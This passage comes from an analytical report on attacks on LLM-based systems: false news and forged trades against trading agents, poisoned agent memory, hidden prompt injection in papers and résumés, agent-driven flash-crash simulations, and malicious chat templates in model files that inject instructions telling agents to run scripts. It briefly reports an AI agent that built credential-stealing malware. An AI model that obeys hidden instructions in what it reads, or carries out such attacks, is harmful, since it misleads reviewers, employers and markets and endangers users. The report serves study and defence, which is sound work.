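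The procedural agent returned 5.83% under fake news. The paper describes this as close to the agent's baseline, but it is about six times the 0.91% or 0.99% that the paper's other tables give for the agent without an attack. The researchers did not report a run of the procedural agent with true news, so it is impossible to tell whether fake news hurt it. The agent had less to lose from a false story because it invested only 27% of its money on average, compared with 69% for the adaptive agent under the same attack.

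The claim about records depends mainly on the 61% loss, but the two designs received opposite false reports. Buying stops when the agent runs out of cash. Short selling brings cash in, so it has no such limit, and it loses money in a rising market. The adaptive agent might have lost just as much if it had received the other report.

The forged trades allow a fairer comparison, because both agents faced the same kind of attack. The adaptive agent's return fell by 5.9 percentage points and the procedural agent's by 1.2. Without the attack, the adaptive agent had invested 75% of its money on average and the procedural agent 24%. Dividing each loss by the share invested gives 8.0 points for the adaptive agent and 4.8 for the procedural agent, which still did better. This evidence goes against the paper's conclusion, but it is weak because the number of runs is unknown.

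Later studies give better evidence on false news, although they compare single agents with teams of agents, which is not quite the same as comparing adaptive and procedural designs. In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) fed negative fake posts about Apple to several systems and averaged the results of five runs. When 15% of the posts a system read were fake, a single agent's return for the month fell by 5.2 percentage points, while the return of a staged system with separate analysts, a coordinator and a risk controller fell by only 0.6 points. When 75% were fake, the single agent's return fell by 5.4 points and the staged system's by 4.4. The staged design therefore gave much less protection when most of the posts were fake. The test covered one stock in one month, so the exact figures may not carry over elsewhere.

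Wang and Saxena compared four layouts with the same model, market data and fake items.

| Layout | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| One agent | 75% |
| News analyst, then risk evaluator, then trader | 28% |
| Three analysts, then an agent that combines their reports, then trader | 9% |
| Three analysts who debate, then trader | 74% |

In all three team layouts, the fake story got into the work of at least one agent before reaching the trader. In the two layouts that helped, an agent in between compared the story with other evidence, and the trader received a more cautious summary. In the debate, the analysts repeated the story to one another until it looked like a shared conclusion. Adding agents therefore helped only when one of them checked the others' claims.

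In Na and colleagues' tests with GPT-4.1, a central layout, in which one agent combined three analysts' reports and made the decision, was on average the most vulnerable of four team layouts. One possible reason Wang and Saxena's result was more favourable to central layouts is that they gave the final decision to a separate trader.

A majority vote among the three analysts protected well against forced sales but poorly against forced purchases. With a vote, false news or social media posts could force a sale less than 2% of the time, but a purchase 44% to 51% of the time. The attacker controlled one of the two votes needed for a majority, and on 45% of the days when an attack could change the outcome, at least one of the other analysts already favoured buying.

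To summarize the effect of layout, Na and colleagues propose the score

(1 − p) / (1 + k),

where k is the number of extra stages that combine reports before the decision, and p is 1 if the agents vote and 0 if they don't. A higher score means that more of a false signal should survive. The score matched the average ranking of the four layouts fairly well, but its correlation with individual results was only 0.18. It assumes that every extra stage weakens a false report, and language models sometimes repeat and strengthen one instead.

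### Poisoned memory outside finance

The attacker in *TradeTrap* could write to the agent's files, which requires inside access. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticizes earlier research on memory attacks for making similar assumptions. Many agents keep what they learn from one session to the next, so an attacker may only need to place false information where the agent will read it. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used documents and web pages to plant false memories about a user. GPT-5.5 stored them in up to 99.8% of cases, and the memories could stay inactive until a much later conversation.

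Storing a false memory is only the first step. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, followed planted instructions through five memory systems while an agent did office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. They added the text once, to the result of a single tool call, and then let the agent continue with its normal work. The share of later tasks affected is the product of two rates:

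affected tasks = share of tasks in which the agent retrieves the text × share of those in which it acts on the text.

| Memory system | Text stored | Text retrieved | Acted on when retrieved | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, refined text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 23% | 21% | 44% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 24% | 20% | 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 24% | 15% | 46% |
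| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 14% | 8% | 21% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 23% | 8% | 9% |

Mem0 and Graphiti had similar results for different reasons. Mem0 stores facts that a language model extracts from each session, and this step often dropped the planted text. Graphiti stored the planted text almost every time, but it retrieves short statements about how things are related, and these often left the text out.

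The last column shows the results after a second language model had refined the text for each memory system. Letta rose from 15% to 46%, mainly because the agent acted far more often on the text it retrieved. Graphiti barely changed. A system's resistance to a simple attack therefore did not reliably predict its resistance to a more careful one.

Planted text could also multiply. If the agent acted on it, the memory system might save a record of that session, which then served as further support for the same instruction. With the refined text, 63% of A-MEM's poisoned retrievals included at least one of these later copies. Deleting the original entry would not remove them.

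The attack was weaker when each memory system already held about 50 harmless conversations. It then affected 5.3% of later tasks with Memora, the highest rate, and none with Letta. But small rates add up over many tasks, and the agent using Memora still carried out the attacker's instruction at least once in 45% of the test runs.

Shared document stores have a similar weakness. Wang and Saxena describe a study in which researchers added articles written by a language model to a news collection and shifted the predictions of forecasting systems that searched it. Naming a different publisher made no difference in that study, but Wang and Saxena's own trading agent depended heavily on whether an item cited a source.

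Checking each memory as the agent saves it may not keep out harmful content. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that these checks were much less effective when the harmful content was spread over several entries or depended on a later trigger. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly protect against memory attacks.

If an attack succeeds, the agent's owner has to find every decision that used the false entry or one of its copies. Ren and colleagues consider this an open problem for trading agents. None of the studies they reviewed recorded everything an investigator would need to reconstruct even one decision.

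## Can the part that gives the score be manipulated?

To mislead a trading agent, an attacker has to get false text into a news feed, a tool or a file. A job applicant or a researcher submitting a paper has an easier task, because they supply the text that the system judges. Employers use language models to screen résumés, some conferences use them to review papers, and AI developers use them to grade other models' answers. The system then applies a rule to the score, such as inviting everyone who scores at least 70 to an interview.

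### Four targets

An attacker can change the outcome through the text being scored, the scorer's instructions, the model's weights or the cut-off.

Applicants and authors control the text, but they rarely know which model will read it. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) points out that authors cannot edit the instructions a reviewer gives a chatbot, so they put their own instructions in the document. Text can also interfere with the standard the model applies. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) describes hidden text in a candidate's profile that contradicts the job requirements.

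The employer or its software supplier writes the scorer's real instructions, so only an insider or someone who has broken into the system can change them. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) compared several sets of instructions for judging models, all clear and well structured, and found that some resisted attacks better than others. An insider could therefore weaken a scorer by replacing one reasonable set of instructions with another, and the change might not look suspicious.

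The supplier of the model controls its weights and could plant a backdoor that gives high scores to texts containing a certain trigger. Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025) cite an example called BadJudge in *When Reject Turns into Accept*. Developers also use judging models to produce feedback for training other models, so the damage could spread to those models too.

An insider can usually change the cut-off, but lowering it also lets in everyone else who scored just below the old one, as in the loan example.

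### Why language models are exposed

Hidden text works because a PDF file stores its characters separately from their colour and size, and programs that extract text usually keep only the characters. White text on a white page, which people cannot see, therefore reaches the model in the same form as visible text.

Prompt injection is possible because the model receives the text it scores through the same channel as its instructions and has to tell the two apart. Developers can mark each part and train models to prioritize the developers' instructions, but this learned behavior sometimes fails. A scoring formula that accepts only numbers doesn't have this weakness.

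The same problem has occurred in court. In August 2026, Mike Masnick of the news site Techdirt reported that a plaintiff without a lawyer had hidden instructions in court filings, then hid more after being caught. Masnick quotes the Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel, who had earlier warned that hidden text in a legal brief could bias an AI summary that a judge relies on.

### Hidden instructions in research papers

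The best-known case came to light in July 2025. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 preprints (papers posted online before peer review). Their lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan and KAIST in South Korea. *AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Only Positive Comments* (Crouse, 2025) also names Columbia University and the University of Washington. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the journal *Nature* independently found 18 such preprints, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries. The institution counts probably differ so much because Nikkei included only lead authors.

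iAfrica reported that a Waseda professor defended the practice as a response to "lazy reviewers" who use AI despite conference bans. But many of these instructions were requests for praise, which aren't needed to catch such reviewers.

It is unclear whether the hidden instructions worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one and found that the model rated the paper very highly even without it. With the instruction, the model still listed weaknesses, although the instruction told it not to. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found that simple hidden instructions could raise acceptance to 100%, but many models already accepted more than 95% of papers without them. In a test in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025), hidden instructions had no effect when the reviewer explicitly asked the model for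 criticism.

Conferences responded with penalties. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the 2026 rules of three large AI conferences. CVPR and ICLR treat hidden instructions as collusion, and CVPR may reject the paper without review. ICML can extend the rejection to the author's and co-authors' other submissions. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) reports that guidelines in South Korea also ban hidden prompts.

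Some conference organizers also adopted the technique. ICML and another large conference, NeurIPS, hid instructions in the papers they sent to reviewers in 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). NeurIPS's instructions told a language model to include telltale phrases in its review. ICML identified hundreds of reviewers this way who had used AI when they weren't supposed to, and it rejected just under 500 papers, about 2% of submissions, over violations of its policy on AI in reviewing.

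In November 2026, the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted a paper from a biomechanics journal because it contained hidden instructions (Retraction Watch, *‘Give this paper a good review’*, 2026; Times Higher Education, *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation*, 2026). *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (Tomorrow's Publisher, 2026) reports that the paper's authors confirmed adding the text to a revised version, in white one-point type in the data-availability statement.

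### Testing the score and the decision

Choi and colleagues measured both the score and the recommendation that followed from it. In *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* (Choi, Jun and colleagues, 2026), they gave three older models four versions of one urology paper, three of them with deliberate flaws, and ran each condition 30 times. Hidden text that praised the paper and recommended acceptance had these effects:

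| Model | Average score without hidden text (1–5) | Average score with hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.14 | 4.85 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.00 | 4.99 |

For all three models, the share of recommendations to accept rose from 0% to nearly 100%. Claude's score rose by only one point, but that was enough to change almost every recommendation.

The researchers then told the models to be strict. When the hidden text was present, Gemini and Claude still recommended acceptance every time. GPT-4o mini almost never did, but its scores rose and it asked for only minor revisions. The hidden text also reduced how often the models found all the flaws, from 18.9% of cases to 8.5%. Because every version came from a single paper, the results may not hold for other subjects or kinds of error.

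Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) tested four models from 2025 or earlier on 180 medical manuscripts in *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*. They asked each model whether to accept or reject each manuscript, then hid an instruction in the manuscript that recommended the opposite. This changed 608 of the 720 recommendations, or 84%. When they told the models to disregard any recommendation inside the manuscript, 553 still changed, or 77%. They conclude that a warning makes no meaningful difference.

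That conclusion depends on combining two very different attacks: hidden instructions to accept a manuscript and hidden instructions to reject it. The models had accepted most manuscripts at first, so most of the instructions were to reject, which no author would want.

| Model | Rejections changed to acceptances, no warning | With warning | Acceptances changed to rejections, no warning | With warning |
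|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 25 of 27 | 17 of 27 | 124 of 153 | 133 of 153 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 161 of 165 | 145 of 165 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 177 of 177 | 177 of 177 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15 of 32 | 3 of 32 | 88 of 148 | 67 of 148 |
| Total | 58 of 77 | 31 of 77 | 550 of 643 | 522 of 643 |

The warning reduced the success rate for turning a rejection into an acceptance, the change an author would want, from 75% to 40%. Both figures may overstate the effect of the hidden text, because the researchers did not repeat any reviews without it, and a model that accepts most papers might accept a rejected one on a second reading anyway.

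A model could notice the hidden text and still be influenced by it. After the warning, DeepSeek-V3 pointed out the text in 61% of manuscripts but changed its recommendation in 99%. A system that only records whether the model noticed an attack would overstate the model's resistance.

Sahoo and colleagues compared 13 models on up to 200 documents, using 15 kinds of hidden text. Their scale ran from 0 to 35, with a new decision category roughly every five points. The most effective attacks raised the average score by about 14 points for two open models, Mistral Small and Gemma 3, enough to move any paper up by at least two categories. Most of the attacks hardly changed GPT-5's scores. The smaller GPT-5 Mini's scores rose by up to about 1.8 points, which would change the category only of papers already close to a boundary.

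The size of a model did not predict its resistance. Attacks raised the scores given by Qwen 3, with 30 billion parameters, by at most about 2.3 points, while Gemma 3, with 27 billion, was among the least resistant models. Some attacks backfired. For example, hidden claims that experts had endorsed a paper lowered the score Gemma gave it by almost four points.

These results suggest that some newer models resist crude hidden instructions better than the ones Choi and colleagues tested. But *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer* describes 5,600 tests in which ChatGPT followed hidden instructions 78% of the time and Gemini 86%. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) includes a 2025 study of models that judge text, code and arguments, in which the most successful attack worked in 73.8% of cases. It also covers a 2024 attack that two types of detector missed at least 70% of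 the time.

### Hidden text in real résumés

Few studies have looked at what real applicants do. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés from the recruiting company hireEZ and flagged 2,030 (about 1%) for hidden text meant to influence screening.

In more than 90% of the flagged résumés, the hidden text contained lists of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement, but no instructions. Applicants were hiding text before language models screened résumés. The share of résumés flagged was between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, when hidden words could help a résumé pass a keyword search. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by late 2025.

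The researchers call 1% a conservative estimate, but their detector produced both false positives and false negatives. Manual checks suggest that about 86% of its flags were correct, which would lower the figure to 0.9%. They also checked 100 résumés that neither of their two detectors had flagged and found no hidden text, but with a sample that small, up to 3% of the unflagged résumés could still contain some.

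General detectors for prompt injection did badly on these résumés. One found 87% of the résumés with hidden text, but fewer than 1% of its flags were correct. Two others found only 5% and 7% of the résumés with hidden text. A hidden list of programming languages reads like any other part of a résumé, so it can't be identified from the words alone. The researchers' main detector looks for text that a person could not see, then uses a language model to check whether the text is an attempt at manipulation. It costs about $0.0001 per résumé.

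The study did not measure whether hidden text helped anyone get an interview. hireEZ's data did not include hiring decisions, and the researchers chose not to test attacks on systems that were screening real people.

### How the cut-off changes the effect

The value of a higher score depends on how far the applicant is from the cut-off. In an invented example where applicants need 70 points for an interview, an attack that adds five points changes the outcome only for those who would otherwise score at least 65 but less than 70.

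| Candidate | Honest score | Score after the attack | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 55 | Still a rejection |
| B | 67 | 72 | Rejection becomes an interview |
| C | 74 | 79 | Still an interview |

If every candidate used the attack, decisions would change only for those scoring between 65 and 69. The average rise in score is therefore a poor measure of harm unless researchers also report how many candidates score near the cutoff.

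Real scores vary from run to run, so the line is less sharp than the table suggests. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, reports on a University of Auckland study of almost 14,000 AI reviews. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave a paper the same score in all ten runs for only 56.5% of papers. If scores vary around an average s with standard deviation σ, and follow a normal distribution, the chance of reaching a cut-off c is

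P = Φ((s − c) / σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. With σ = 4, the attack raises candidate B's chance of an interview from 23% to 69%. Candidate A's chance remains close to zero.

If the employer interviews the ten highest-scoring candidates instead of everyone who scores above 70, each candidate who cheats their way into the top ten pushes an honest one out. But if every candidate gained five points, the ranking would stay the same.

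Cut-offs also affect how to read the results of Li and colleagues, who raised scores without hidden text. They had a language model reword a paper's abstract, scored each version with an AI reviewer and kept the highest-scoring one. They tested this on 80 rejected conference papers and 20 published journal articles, with GPT 5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash as reviewers. The best of three methods raised scores by a statistically significant amount for about 38% of the conference papers. For those papers, the average rise on a ten-point scale was 0.88 with GPT and 1.31 with Gemini.

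Li and colleagues emphasize that the attack succeeded most often on papers that the AI reviewer had clearly rejected. More than half of these gained significantly, compared with fewer than 30% of borderline papers. But the attack counted as a success if it raised the score, even if the decision stayed the same. The clearly rejected papers began below 4, so a typical rise of about 1.25 would leave even the best of them near 5, short of the 6 that counts as a marginal acceptance. Borderline papers gained only about 0.75, but that is enough to lift a paper already above 5.25 past 6.

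The evidence for journal articles is weaker. The attack succeeded on four of the 20 with Gemini and on one with GPT. The researchers' statistical test would produce one success in 20 by chance.

### Does human review catch the change?

People who read a document on a screen usually miss hidden text, and the retracted biomechanics paper was published with its hidden instructions in place. People tend to find hidden text when they handle the file in another way. The computer scientist Sören Auer noticed the NeurIPS organizers' hidden prompts after converting a paper to a Word document. Nick Brown, who investigates problems in research papers, found another hidden instruction in a preprint's figure by searching the file for the word "ignore".

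Finding hidden text does not reveal who put it there. Auer first rejected the paper, assuming its authors had added the text, and withdrew the objection only after finding similar text in a second paper. A record of who changed each version of a file would have prevented this mistake.

A reviewer who judges the paper independently could also correct a wrong score without noticing the attack. This protection is weaker if the reviewer starts from the AI's report, especially since hidden text can make the report list fewer flaws. The reviewer may also have had an AI write the review. Li and colleagues cite an estimate by the detection company Pangram that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI, although such detection is imperfect.

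Li and colleagues warn that inflated AI reviews could influence the people who make the final decision, but they did not test this. Researchers could do so by giving editors the same papers with honest and inflated AI reviews and comparing their decisions. None of the studies described here did this, so the value of human review in these systems remains largely unmeasured.

The stage at which people review the scores also matters. At the Agents4Science conference, AI models reviewed every paper and human experts then examined those that scored above 4.0. The experts could catch a bad paper with an inflated score, but would never see a good one that the models had wrongly scored below the line. An employer who interviews only the highest-scoring applicants misses the same kind of error. The interview may expose a candidate who hid false skills in an application, but the employer will not meet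 the honest candidate who lost an interview place as a result.

### When does good presentation become manipulation?

Most of what job applicants do to present themselves well is legitimate. Using the employer's term for a skill, for example, helps a recruiter as well as a machine. Hiding the same term in white text is manipulation, even if the applicant has the skill, because the recruiter cannot see the claim or ask about it. A visible lie is also manipulation, although a scorer with no technical flaw could give credit for it.

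Rewording is harder to classify, because the most effective of Li and colleagues' three methods told the language model to write clearly, stay faithful to the paper and avoid exaggeration, as a good editor would. Unlike an editor, the program typically tried 20 versions against an AI reviewer and kept whichever scored highest. This cost about $1 per paper.

The clearest sign of a problem is that the AI reviewers' ratings for soundness and contribution rose more than those for presentation, although the experiments and results had not changed. However, the researchers assumed without checking that human experts would see the original and reworded papers as equally good. If the new abstracts explained the work better, part of the increase could be deserved.

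A ban on hidden text does not cover this practice. A rule against revising a paper with AI feedback would be hard to enforce and would conflict with what some conferences encourage. For example, ICML 2026 offered authors a tool for getting AI feedback on their papers before the submission deadline.

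## What happens when many systems share the same component?

A job applicant who hides text in a résumé changes one score, but an attacker who corrupts a component that many systems share can change many decisions at once without attacking any of those systems directly. The shared component can be a news feed, a price feed, a model, a software package or the computer that runs the systems.

When systems share a component, their errors tend to coincide. Suppose a false report has a 10% chance of fooling each of 100 trading systems. On average it fools ten of them, whether or not their errors are independent. If the errors are independent, the chance that it fools more than half is practically zero, but if all 100 systems run the same model on the same feed and always make the same decision, there is a 10% chance that it fools them all.

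Language models' errors are often correlated. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a study in which the forecasts of ten models were worth only about as much as 1.4 independent ones. By the standard formula, averaging n equally correlated forecasts is equivalent to averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so this result corresponds to a correlation ρ of about 0.68.

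### Fifteen designs and one headline

Wang and Saxena examined 15 published designs for trading agents, 14 of which take news as input. Twelve of the 15 used a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. No paper describes a way to stop trading without first waiting for the language model, and none describes a system that both records where a news item came from and requires a second source to confirm it.

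Seven of the designs have public code, and none of that code enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. QuantAgent's code lacks the risk agent and the stop-loss that its paper describes. These are research prototypes that cannot send orders to a broker, so the missing limits matter only if someone connects the code to an account without adding them.

The researchers then measured how three current models trade: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model held 300 shares of a large US company and had to reply with an order to buy, sell or hold. In half the cases, the input included an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in every case with the report, and Luna sold in 77% of them. Nearly every sale was of all 300 shares. The models had to reply immediately and could not look for confirmation, so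 an agent with a search tool might do better.

The models reacted differently to prices. Luna never traded without the headline, but DeepSeek usually sold after a sharp fall if it was already losing money.

Wang and Saxena also replayed four real hoaxes. One was a false report of an attack on the White House, which hackers posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013. Luna almost always held its shares and usually replied that the report needed confirmation. When the tweet named Barack Obama, Gemini sold in 28% of cases, and in many of the others it identified the old hoax. When the tweet said "the President" instead, Gemini sold in 96% of cases. Testing a model on famous hoaxes can therefore make it look more careful than it would be with a new hoax.

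### How the simulated market works

To find out what such decisions would do to a market, the researchers simulated one hour of trading in a single share. Each second, the price changes by

λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + noise,

where λ is the amount by which one share moves the price. It starts at $0.0004 and rises up to fivefold when the price is volatile, because there were fewer willing buyers as volatility rose in the flash crash of 2010. The share is always worth $100. Value traders buy when the price is lower and sell when it is higher, at a rate of 80 shares per second for each dollar of difference.

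Each agent holds 300 shares and follows the decisions measured for one of the three models. It decides once every 240 seconds, about the shortest time TradingAgents, a popular open-source design, takes to decide. The agents decide at staggered times, so their orders arrive over four minutes.

If other traders sell s shares per second, the price falls until the value traders are buying s shares per second. This happens when the price is s/80 dollars below the share's value of $100, which is a fall of s/80 percent.

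| Sellers | Shares sold | Duration | Shares per second | Calculated fall | Average deepest fall in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large ordinary sale | 120,000 | 10 minutes | 200 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Crash like that of 2010 | 220,000 | 5 minutes | 733 | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents after the headline | about 112,000 | 4 minutes | 467 | 5.8% | 9.6% |

The agents sell slightly fewer shares than are sold in the ordinary sale, but they sell them more than twice as fast. The price also falls further than the calculation predicts, probably because orders for 300 shares sometimes arrive close together and the resulting volatility raises λ. Two of the researchers' variations support this explanation. With 200 agents, the headline usually caused a crash, but there was no crash when each agent split its sale into four smaller orders, or when λ stayed constant.

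Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a fall of at least 5%, and they ran each setting 50 times. The headline caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, in 92% with 200 and in every run with 300 or more. Results for the other two models were within eight percentage points of these, and with 400 agents the market crashed in every run, whichever model they used. Without agents, the headline lowered the price by 0.1%. An attacker who had sold the share short first would profit from the crash without breaking into any agent.

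The agents could also worsen a crash when nobody was attacking. In the crash modelled on 2010, 400 DeepSeek agents sold as the price fell, which increased the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%. Luna agents, which ignored the price, had no effect on it.

### What the simulation assumes

The figure of 400 agents depends on the depth of the market. In the simulation, selling $12 million worth of shares lowers the price by 2.6%, which is typical of a thinly traded share. In a market five times as deep, a crash took about 1,500 agents. The broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents by September 2026, so 1,500 would be about 1% of them. But all 1,500 would have to hold about $30,000 of the same share and react in the same way.

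All the agents also take the same time to decide. When the researchers gave each agent its own decision cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, though 600 crashed it in 97%. Giving the agents five different investing styles reduced the crash rate with 200 agents to 4%, but 400 agents still caused a crash every time.

The other participants are simpler than those in a real market. The value traders never respond to a suspected hoax by buying more aggressively, and the company never denies the report. Doubling the number of value traders prevented a crash with 200 agents but not with 400.

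The simulated agents followed a table of earlier answers, whereas real agents would react to prices that their own sales had changed. This difference turned out not to matter much. When Luna made each decision live after the headline, the market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and 5 of 5 with 400, as it had with the table.

The simulation is therefore weak evidence about how many agents it would take to crash a particular share. It is better evidence that large groups of agents can cause a crash by selling whole positions within minutes, because this happened under almost every variation.

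### Why the exchange's pause did not help

US exchanges pause trading in a share if its price stays too far from its recent average. In the simulation, the price could not move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes, and trading paused for five minutes if the price stayed at that limit for 15 seconds. The headline never triggered a pause in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents, because the sales were spread over four minutes and the average fell along with the price. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price still fell by 8.2%.

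The researchers tested three controls that the published designs lack:

- An automatic halt freezes new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute.
- Hard limits cap each agent's position and stop it from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full position.
- A second-source rule lets an agent act on a headline only if another source confirms it.

The halt and the hard limits work outside the language model. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

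| Control | Fake headline | Ordinary sale | Crash like that of 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The second-source rule worked best against the headline but did nothing when agents reacted to prices. It also has to work for nearly all agents. When it failed for half of the 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs, unless the agents also had the halt and the hard limits.

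The limits worked because they stopped the agents from trading. With an ordinary stop-loss, which sells the shares at a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks, because each forced sale pushed other agents past their own thresholds. But the halt also stopped 400 DeepSeek agents about 0.6 times in an hour with no shock.

The simulation gave the halt and the limits to all agents at once. An owner who adds them to one agent can limit the losses in that account, but cannot stop everyone else's agents from selling.

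### The Emulex hoax

A false report moved a real company's share price in the same way long before language models traded shares. In August 2000, Mark Jakob sent a fake press release about Emulex, a maker of networking equipment, to Internet Wire, a distribution service where he had worked. In it, he claimed that Emulex was under investigation, that its chief executive had resigned and that it would correct its earnings. Internet Wire published the release, and news organizations including Bloomberg repeated it.

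Emulex lost $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) account that Wang and Saxena cite. Nasdaq then halted trading, the company denied the report, and the shares recovered most of the loss the same day. Jakob had sold Emulex shares short and made about $240,000 in all. A court later sentenced him to 44 months in prison.

He wanted to change other people's decisions, and he did it through a feed that thousands of investors shared. The case also shows a weakness of the second-source rule. Several outlets carried the story, but all relied on the same press release. When Wang and Saxena gave this release to the three models, with the company's name replaced, each model sold its whole position every time.

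### Mango Markets and a true but misleading price

In the Mango Markets case of 2022, the shared component was an oracle, a feed that reports prices from other exchanges, and the price it reported was real. Mango was a cryptocurrency exchange that ran on automated programs, and its customers could borrow against their holdings there. The programs used the oracle to value these holdings.

In October 2022, a trader named Avraham Eisenberg used two accounts to take both sides of a large bet on the price of MNGO, Mango's own thinly traded token. He then bought the token on the exchanges that supplied the feed, and its price rose more than tenfold in about half an hour. The programs counted the profit on one side of his bet as collateral, and he borrowed against it to withdraw about $110 million that other customers had deposited. He later returned about $67 million under a deal that Mango's token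 holders had approved.

This attack can be profitable. Suppose a platform lends up to half the value of a customer's holdings, and someone owns tokens worth $4 million. They could normally borrow $2 million. If they spend $5 million pushing the token's price to ten times its usual level, they can borrow $20 million and never repay it. They lose the $5 million and the tokens, worth $4 million at the normal price, so they gain $11 million. The attack works best with a thinly traded token, because moving its price takes less money.

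Like the loan applicant whose employer paid several months' wages at once, Eisenberg changed the thing being measured. He did not alter the feed or send it a false figure. Only one platform was affected, but all its lenders lost access to their money because they shared one pool of deposits.

In April 2024, a New York jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025, the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, overturned all three convictions. He threw out the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district, and he acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the evidence did not show that Eisenberg had made a false statement to Mango. In ruling on the district, the judge did not decide whether the trades were illegal manipulation. At the time, Eisenberg also faced civil suits from the SEC and the US commodities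 regulator.

### Model files with hidden instructions

A single model file can spread to many computers. Many people who run language models on their own computers download them from the website Hugging Face as GGUF files, which contain a model's weights and settings. One setting is the chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. Whoever writes the template can make it add instructions to every conversation without changing the weights, and these instructions never appear in the chat window.

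Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports a scan of all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious models, uploaded by two accounts and downloaded 2,428 times by the next day. Despite the title, the number of victims is unknown. Düzgün acknowledges that a download count is not a count of people, as the German site KIberblick notes in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026).

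ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that an account called Mir2k published two of the models, which had 1,946 downloads. The files contained a program that steals passwords, targets cryptocurrency wallets, spies through the webcam and uses idle computers to mine cryptocurrency. The template included an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command, and the program started only if the user ran that command.

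The attacker added this instruction on 26 November, two to four days after uploading the files. Anyone who downloaded a file before then got the malicious program but nothing to start it, so the number of infected computers is probably well below 1,946.

The other account, timdedid, published three models with 482 downloads. When a user's message contained a common phrase, the template added a false system instruction that told an agent to download and run a script. The attack could work only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown. The attack aimed to change what an agent decided to do, but only as a way to run code.

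By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five models. A copy of one was still available on another site, Ollama, where it had 173 downloads.

Templates are easier to inspect than weights. The company Pillar Security, which described this type of attack in 2025, argues in *From discovery to large scale validation* that anyone who reads a template can spot such instructions, but that few people treat templates as code that needs checking.

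HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes another malicious model on Hugging Face, a fake copy of an OpenAI model that came with a program that steals data. It was downloaded more than 200,000 times before its removal in May 2026. heise online reported on earlier malicious models on the site that gave attackers remote access to infected computers.

In November 2026, an AI agent published models that stole login details, ThreatRoundup reports in *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The first test ran on the agent's own computer and exposed the agent's keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories, and the security company JFrog found no sign of another victim.

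### The compromise of LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a program that lets an organization send requests to models from many companies. It stores the keys to the organization's accounts with those companies, so an attacker who controls one LiteLLM server can gain access to every model service it uses.

On 21 October 2026, attackers used LiteLLM's official release system to publish a malicious version. The system also signed it, according to KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026), so checking the signature would not have protected users.

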